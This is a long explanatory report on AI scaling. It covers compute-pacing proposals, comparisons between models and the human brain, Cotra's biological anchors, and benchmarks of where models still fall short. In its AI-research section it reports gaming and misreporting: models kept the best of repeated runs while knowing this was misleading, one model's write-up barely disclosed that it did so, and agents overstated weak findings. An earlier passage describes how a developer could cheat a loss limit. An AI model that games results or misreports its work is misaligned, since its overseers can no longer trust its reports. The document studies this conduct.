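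Companies have also slowed themselves down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 17% in six weeks, and the company's smaller experiments continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief, but its leaders named no outside body that could verify such a pause.

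Pachocki's proposal could have a larger effect. He wants developers to agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until they have a better way to monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of checking the reasoning that models write down. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI's models would reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 within about six months, and Pachocki expects major new abilities in that range. A limit there would stop larger pretraining runs in 2027, years before power or latency could.

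Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing development but objects to relying on loss, partly because companies' loss figures aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which would make them seem closer to any common limit. Kaplan worries more that companies would put more effort into RL instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica notes that Kaplan also objects that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

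Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think comparing companies' models would be easy, because an outside body could test them all on the same text. They worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every word with a Z in it, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

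They also agree with Kaplan that better methods would pile up unused during a pause. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could use them to catch up quickly with the old trend. They still favour the proposal because it would gain some time and could be improved later.

RL would limit how much time a cap on loss could gain. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests restricting all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, including RL and experiments as well as pretraining. Companies would find this broader restriction harder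 to evade by switching methods, but someone would have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities.

### Which limit comes first?

Without a binding agreement, the supply of chips will probably be the first limit to growth, and it is already having an effect. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic has had to accept costly short-term contracts. These are signs that companies with money to spend can't get all the computing power they want.

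The leading AI companies have grown their compute faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, which raises their share from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three years, at the end of 2028. Google, Meta and others want chips too, so the two companies will probably have to slow down before then. Each company can also give a larger share of its own chips to one training run, but only until it has none left for customers.

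After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply, unless developers make them longer. The pace then depends on spending. Epoch calculates that to keep up fourfold growth, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

AI compute would keep growing, though more slowly, if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the old chips keep running, total compute would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. At that rate it would take three years to quadruple, compared with the one year it took OpenAI's compute.

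## How does the scale of today's models compare with the human brain?

A limit on chips or money would matter less if models were already big enough to do everything people can do. The human brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so researchers have long used its size to guess how big a model would need to be. The comparison depends on what they count. By some measures, today's models look thousands of times smaller than a brain, but developers train them on thousands of times as many words as a person ever hears.

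### Parameters and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to the next at a synapse and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and learning changes it. A model's parameters similarly set how strongly one part of the network affects another, so synapses are the natural comparison.

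Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

A few developers still publish the sizes of their models. The Chinese developer Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The figures in the table come from *Kimi K3* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025) and, for a Korean model, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

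| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Synapses per total parameter | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 to 360 | 960 to 9,600 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 100 to 1,000 | 3,100 to 31,000 |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 145 to 1,450 | 3,000 to 30,000 |

Total parameters are probably a fairer comparison with the brain's synapses than active parameters, because the brain is sparse too. If a synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, only 1% to 10% of synapses are in use in any tenth of a second. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token. If total parameters keep growing 1.7-fold a year, as they have since 2020, models will pass 1e14 parameters in about seven years and 1e15 in about eleven.

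### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

A synapse probably stores a less precise number than a parameter does. Carlsmith cites estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse, while developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. At 4.7 bits per synapse and 16 per parameter, 1e14 synapses hold about ten times as many bits as Kimi K3, although there are 36 times as many synapses as parameters. But models usually lose little quality when developers round their parameters to four bits after training, so most of the extra precision probably stores nothing useful. If we count only four bits per parameter, the synapses hold about 40 times as many bits as the model.

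How much computation neurons do is a larger uncertainty. Carlsmith describes work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who used a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron. If real neurons do that much calculation, counting synapses greatly underestimates the brain's computation. But many neurons may duplicate one another's work, in which case a model could do the same job with fewer parts.

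A language model doesn't have to control a body, either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) guesses that GPT-3 was equivalent to at most 10% of a brain, mainly the areas that handle language. If the right comparison is with a tenth of the brain's synapses, the gap for Kimi K3 shrinks to a factor of 4 to 36.

### Operations per second

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can, given the right software. The main estimate multiplies three numbers:

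synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

(1e14 to 1e15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second

The estimate of the average spike rate is based mainly on the brain's energy supply. One analysis that Carlsmith relies on found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. It put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates used 100 as the average.

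The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike simply adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 covers a published estimate of 40 for modelling how the spike's effect changes over 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for processes that nobody has identified yet.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a simulation may need to update each neuron a thousand times a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's voltage, takes about a million FLOP per second per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that is 1e17 FLOP per second, at the top of the range. Simpler models need about a hundredth of that.

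Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 1e21. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also describes a method that scales up from artificial networks that imitate the retina, which gives 1e16 to 1e20. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for somewhat lower numbers than Carlsmith's and treats the brain's compute as an upper bound. The brain's compute is enough for its abilities, but a better design might need less.

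Nobody has been able to check these estimates by building a brain. Researchers have had a map of the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2020 they hadn't built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

At 16-bit precision, one H100 chip has a top speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. By that estimate, the Colossus 2 data centre would match 1.1 million brains, or anywhere from 11,000 to 110 million across Carlsmith's range. Kimi K3 needs about 2e11 FLOP per token, so one copy of Kimi K3 producing three or four tokens a second, the speed of human speech, uses about 7e11 FLOP per second. That is less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and below the bottom of the range.

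### A lifetime of computation

If a brain does 1e15 FLOP per second, it does about 1e24 FLOP by the age of 30, or in about 1e9 seconds. A training run of 1e26 FLOP uses as much computation as about 100 brains do by that age. The next table shows how this comparison changes with the estimate for the brain. It includes Kimi K2, which took about 3e24 FLOP to train, based on its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

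| Brain's FLOP per second | Total in 30 years | Kimi K2, in lifetimes | Run of 1e26 FLOP, in lifetimes | Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP), in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1e22 | 300 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 (central estimate) | 1e24 | 3 | 100 | 500 |
| 1e17 (top of the range) | 1e26 | 0.03 | 1 | 5 |
| 1e21 (Carlsmith doubts that more is needed) | 1e30 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

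Counting only the waking hours of the first 18 years would cut the brain's total computation by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the ten-thousandfold uncertainty about its speed. Carlsmith intended the range to cover learning as well as signalling, so it makes sense to compare it with training compute.

By the central estimate of the brain's computation, training GPT-3 took 0.3 human lifetimes of computation and training GPT-4 took 21. Yet GPT-4 still couldn't do most of what an adult can. Either the brain does far more computation than the central estimate, or people learn much more from each operation, perhaps because much of their ability is innate.

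### A childhood of words

English speakers average about 2.5 words a second in conversation, according to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). A child who heard speech nonstop at that rate for 16 hours a day would have heard just under a billion words by the age of 18, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Real children hear far fewer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says Trinity Large was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, at least 13,000 times as many as any child could hear by that age.

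The 2022 scaling law predicts that a model with 1e14 parameters trained on 1.3 billion tokens would do worse than GPT-3, with a loss of about 2.86 compared with 2.00. The model's size accounts for less than 0.01 of that loss, and the shortage of text for 1.16. Training on the same text repeatedly would be worth at most 16 times as much text by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, and would lower the loss only to 2.23. These inputs are far outside the range that the scaling law was fitted to, but the results suggest that making today's models as large as brains wouldn't let them learn language from as few words as a child does.

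People also learn from their senses. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimates this input at a million bits a second, or 1e15 bits in about 30 years. Trinity Large's training text is about 3e14 bits at 17 bits per token, so by this measure a 30-year-old has received more data than the model. But most of what the eyes take in is redundant. The commenter also mentions Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a well-known author. Sight and hearing can therefore explain only part of the gap in words between people and models.

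### Room to grow, or large enough already?

These comparisons can be used to argue for or against further scaling. Someone who expects much more from scale can point out that the largest open model has at most 3% as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Someone who doesn't think size is what's missing can reply that models have already had about 100 human lifetimes' worth of computation and thousands of childhoods' worth of text, so whatever they still lack must come from something other than more scale.

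The gap in parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. Another commenter under the same post argues that brains and models face opposite constraints. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data. Developers, by contrast, can buy more text and save money by keeping models small, so a model could match a person with far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

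Developers could also build a model close to the size of the brain. A sparse model with 1e14 total parameters and the same share of active parameters as Kimi K3 would have 3.7 trillion active parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 74 trillion tokens and about 1.7e27 FLOP, only three times as much compute as Grok 4. Colossus 2 could train it in a month or two. Matching the high estimate of 1e15 synapses would take 100 times as much compute, which is close to what Epoch AI expects to be feasible in 2030. But it would also take 740 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web contains.

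The strongest argument against the importance of size is that people need much less data than models do. If people learn language from a few thousandths of one percent as much text as a model, they must have a much better way of learning, a better starting point, or both. Adding parameters to a model wouldn't give it either. But a model doesn't have to learn the way a person does to be as capable as one, if there is enough data for what it needs to learn.

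### Does evolution count as training?

Comparing a model's training with a human lifetime treats a newborn brain as untrained. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objects that a brain is more like a pretrained network, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped it before birth. Counting that history would make a person's training far longer than any model's.

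The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is too small to store a pretrained network, since even one bit per synapse would take 1e14 bits. But it can specify how the brain's regions connect, how synapses change with experience and what a baby finds interesting. AI researchers make equivalent choices when they design a model and its training method. Developers don't count decades of earlier experiments in a model's training compute, so it's consistent to leave evolution out of the brain's total. This inheritance may still be why a child needs so few words to learn language.

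Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems have performed roughly 1e41 FLOP over all of evolution, according to Epoch AI. She assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm and that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any time since the first neurons. Her estimate is a million billion times larger than a training run of 1e26 FLOP. Matching it is surely too high a bar for AI, because natural selection uses little information about each animal beyond whether it survived and reproduced, while training corrects a model on every token.

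### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned these comparisons into an influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six guesses at the compute this would take with 2020 methods, called them biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

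| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 20 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% | 200,000 |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | 2 million |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

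Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. She set the lifetime anchor 10,000 times higher than the 1e24 FLOP calculated above, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The horizon is how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. In predicting text, one token may be enough, while in running a company it could take years. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

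training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

Cotra expected a brain-sized network to have about 3e14 parameters and to use 1e16 FLOP for each second of experience, meaning the amount of data a person takes in during one second. If useful feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, training takes a thousand times as much compute. She called this delay, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty.

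Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, spending would rise and methods would improve. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050. In 2022 she raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 to 35%, and by 2050 to 60%, because progress had been surprisingly fast and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough.

### How the anchors have held up

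In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's premises were right but her date was about 20 years too late. He attributes the error to her estimate of how quickly training methods improve. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, whereas Alexander uses a later figure of 200%. Cotra had said that she had researched this part of her model least.

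An error in the assumed growth rate can change the forecast by years. Getting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor requires a 100-billion-fold increase in effective compute. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra's model, that would take 20 years from 2020. At the 10.7-fold growth he gives for the years since, it would take less than 11. With Patel and Han's slower rate of improvement in methods, 1.9-fold a year, it would take about 13.

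Other critics fault the anchors themselves. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's objection to Cotra's assumption that 2020 methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra based that figure on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI methods in 2020.

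That objection is convincing, and it matters more for the comparisons with the brain than Alexander's correction does. Faster progress in methods changes how soon developers reach an anchor, but it isn't evidence that any of the anchors is the right target. Alexander also judges the 2050 date by what forecasters expect now. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so nobody yet knows how much compute it takes.

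Some forecasters now make their estimates without using the brain as a reference. The AI Futures Project, for example, bases its estimate of the compute needed to automate programming on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete.

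## Where do the largest systems still fall short of people, and does scale help?

Estimates of the brain's computation leave open how much scale is enough, so this section looks at what the largest systems can't do. Their abilities are very uneven. In November 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026). Yet when Epoch AI tested six models on its own everyday work in November, none was good enough to replace an employee.

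Epoch first tested AI models on its own work in October, with 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even these fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Models can rank high on the index and still fall short at real work partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them.

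AI systems also fall short of people on freelance work, though the gap is narrowing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder.

The July results also offer a rough test of scale. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%. Anthropic released the two models about a month apart, and if Nesov's guesses are right, Fable took about four times as much training compute. A larger model therefore seems to help with real work. But better methods can help just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Opus 5, a later model from the smaller tier, scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, while Fable 5 scored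 17.4%.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and kept only those that people can solve. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model can't do well just by trying everything.

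Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, when it launched in early 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few weeks later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own way of handling context.

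In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and replaces older parts of a long session with a summary. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | OpenAI's context handling | Cost |
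|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the standard setup but hardly changed it with OpenAI's context handling. The same model could solve nearly every game when it kept its earlier reasoning, so most of its failures in the standard setup must have come from losing track of that reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play, so the higher score is probably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize will report both scores, and thinks a truly general system should be able to manage with only its own notes.

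Better memory explains only part of the improvement, and the model itself also became much better at working out unfamiliar rules. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the same two changes raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, still far behind Astra. In May, an agent with memory and code tools had reached only 5.2%, according to the leaderboard in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. OpenAI credits research on pretraining, RL and alignment together and hasn't published Astra's training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the model's improvement came from scale.

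At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. But the games are much simpler than most real situations, because the same action always has the same effect and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's score proof of general intelligence.

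### Getting better with practice

A model can solve a new game in one session and, by default, retain nothing for the next, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Clark quotes a start-up, Noeri, which describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen" and has raised $110 million to change that. A developer could keep adjusting the parameters as the model works, but training on new material tends to damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Most systems instead learn during use by writing notes and reading them later.

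Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough of the tested part takes an experienced person two to four hours. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, in which three leading models played 30 times and didn't improve. A good player avoids "fatigue", which uses up the cards needed to keep playing. An expert takes 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a player who moves at random takes 3.5, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Written advice from an experienced player gained them only two to three and a half objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

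Epoch AI concluded in July that more inference compute couldn't overcome every weakness and that models remained "fairly limited by their training distributions". But within months, according to Epoch, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch then banned the card so that the test would measure broader skill. The best human player had used the same trick.

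A model may score high because it started out better rather than because it learned, so Epoch measures learning by subtracting a model's score when it gets only two playthroughs from its score after ten. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and two to three for other leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. More recently, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved almost as much as people do over ten playthroughs, as Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

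The comparison with people is rough. Thirteen people finished the human trial, all from the benchmark creators' own networks. Epoch measured their learning from their first two games to their last two, and they knew the first games wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. According to an outside audit in July, Epoch's setup also held models back, for instance by not warning them before it summarised their earlier play. Both problems may make models look further behind people at this kind of learning than they are.

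Evidence over longer periods is still missing. Ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours, about a week's work, whereas an employee may go on improving for years. Epoch also tried 18 playthroughs but stopped in September because the extra ones had little effect, though that was before the latest models. Notes can record that a certain deck works badly, but they're less suited to skills that people find hard to put into words, and a model has to use tokens to reread them.

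Adding software to manage a model's memory doesn't necessarily help. A 2026 benchmark runs models through sequences of tasks in fields such as software engineering, once with memory of the earlier tasks and once without. Models did better when the earlier work was left in their context than when they used products designed to manage memory, according to the summary in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026).

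### Choosing what to try next

Models can write and run the code for an AI experiment, but they have had more trouble deciding which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests this by asking a model to match a recent human invention it has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to find a better way of training models after pretraining. The human invention to match was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

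On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for Sol's method slowing training and excluded gains that broke the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. If results vary randomly, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a useless method can look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

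Epoch then tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, and Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the paper. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models had trouble making a good idea work even when it was available to them, so a lack of original ideas can't be the only problem.

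*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, letting them choose their own approach. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

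The agents' early ideas were close to those of the original authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in almost all the same ways.

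Few people could write a publishable paper in six days either, and the original authors took months. But the agents finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their model budget, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. The study's larger weakness is that it covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have problems too. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

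Other tests of independent research also found failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four projects, three of which failed before completion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models tested in November missed their targets on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning challenges, each with a 12-hour limit. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found large differences between the models' results, but no fundamentally new method.

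Results are very different when a computer can score the outcome. Anthropic had nine agents work on training a strong model with help from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can in a week, but the project cost only about $18,000.

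Models learn best from quick, reliable feedback, and research often provides neither. A computer can check even a famous theorem's formal proof in minutes, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take a year. This is the horizon problem that worried Cotra. If it explains the shortfall, models' research judgement should still improve, but more slowly than their mathematics did.

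The largest systems do seem to be improving. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than those of a year earlier would have. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that when three models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier, Fable 5 introduced new ideas while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, which is another hint that the larger model has an advantage. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says it now has an automated research "intern" that can do several days of well-defined work under human direction, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

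### Housework

Physical work in ordinary homes is probably a larger shortfall than any of these. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robot software on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. An adult would find most of these chores easy, but the winning system scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks, according to the team that built it (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, 2025). A robot in a real home would also have to deal with problems such as worn motors and pets. The result is a year old, and the best systems have probably improved since.

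Scaling up language models does little to improve robots' physical skills directly, because very little text describes how hard to grip a wet glass. Recordings of robots would help, but people have to make them, usually in real time. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model π0.5 on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, roughly the time a person is awake in 25 days, along with web data and recordings of other robots.

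Robots running π0.5 got better at chores in homes they had never seen as the model's training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home. This suggests that housework robots are held back by a lack of data from varied homes, which developers have hardly begun to scale up, rather than by a general limit on scaling.

### The case for a missing ingredient

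Ilya Sutskever thinks the shortfalls have a common cause, which is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He compared today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours would probably have the better career. Developers choose RL tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. If the skills don't carry over to other work, models will get excellent scores and still make basic mistakes in ordinary use.

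Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field is returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He expects further scaling to improve models, but not to give them a person's ability to learn. His company has less compute than its rivals and is betting on research, so he has an interest in this view being right. He is also an unusual sceptic, because he helped start the age of scaling at OpenAI.

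The strongest support for his view is how little experience people need to learn language as children or driving as teenagers. But a fair comparison is hard to make. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, discusses the contrast between a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours and self-driving systems trained on billions of miles. The teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. The post attributes to Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, the view that the gap shows much better algorithms are still to be found. Byrnes replied that he agreed the driving comparison was unfair, but that his point had been that AI which can do everything people do doesn't exist yet.

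A fairer test lets both people and models use their past experience, then measures how much each needs to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 does roughly this, and Astra needed fewer actions than most people. The results from Earthborne Rangers are consistent with this. Both tests are games, so the results don't refute Sutskever's claim, but it was easier to defend in November 2025 than it is a year later.

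Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and left in late 2025 to start his own company, argues that most of what people know about the physical world never gets written down, so a system can't learn it from text. He also rejects predicting video frame by frame, because nobody can predict the exact position of every leaf in the wind. He proposes a system that converts each part of a scene into a compact description and learns to predict the description of a hidden part from those of the visible parts. Such a system could ignore the leaves and still learn that a ball will fall.

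LeCun also argued that errors build up as a model writes, much as they do in Sinha and colleagues' chain of steps. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of 10,000 tokens stays correct less than 0.01% of the time. But the assumption that models can't recover turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and get the right answer, because RL has taught them to notice mistakes and go back.

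LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, except for one of his examples. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly say that it does. Astra went further in ARC-AGI-3, where it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to plan. But describing how objects move is still very different from physically handling them, so robots provide a better test of LeCun's view.

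### Do shortfalls last?

Critics often list things that AI models can't do, and later models often do them. ARC Prize expected inefficient exploration to remain a weakness, and Epoch AI found in July that models didn't learn from practice. Both claims were out of date by the end of the year. In six months, AI models went from winning almost no games of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best models still win at most 20% of the time.

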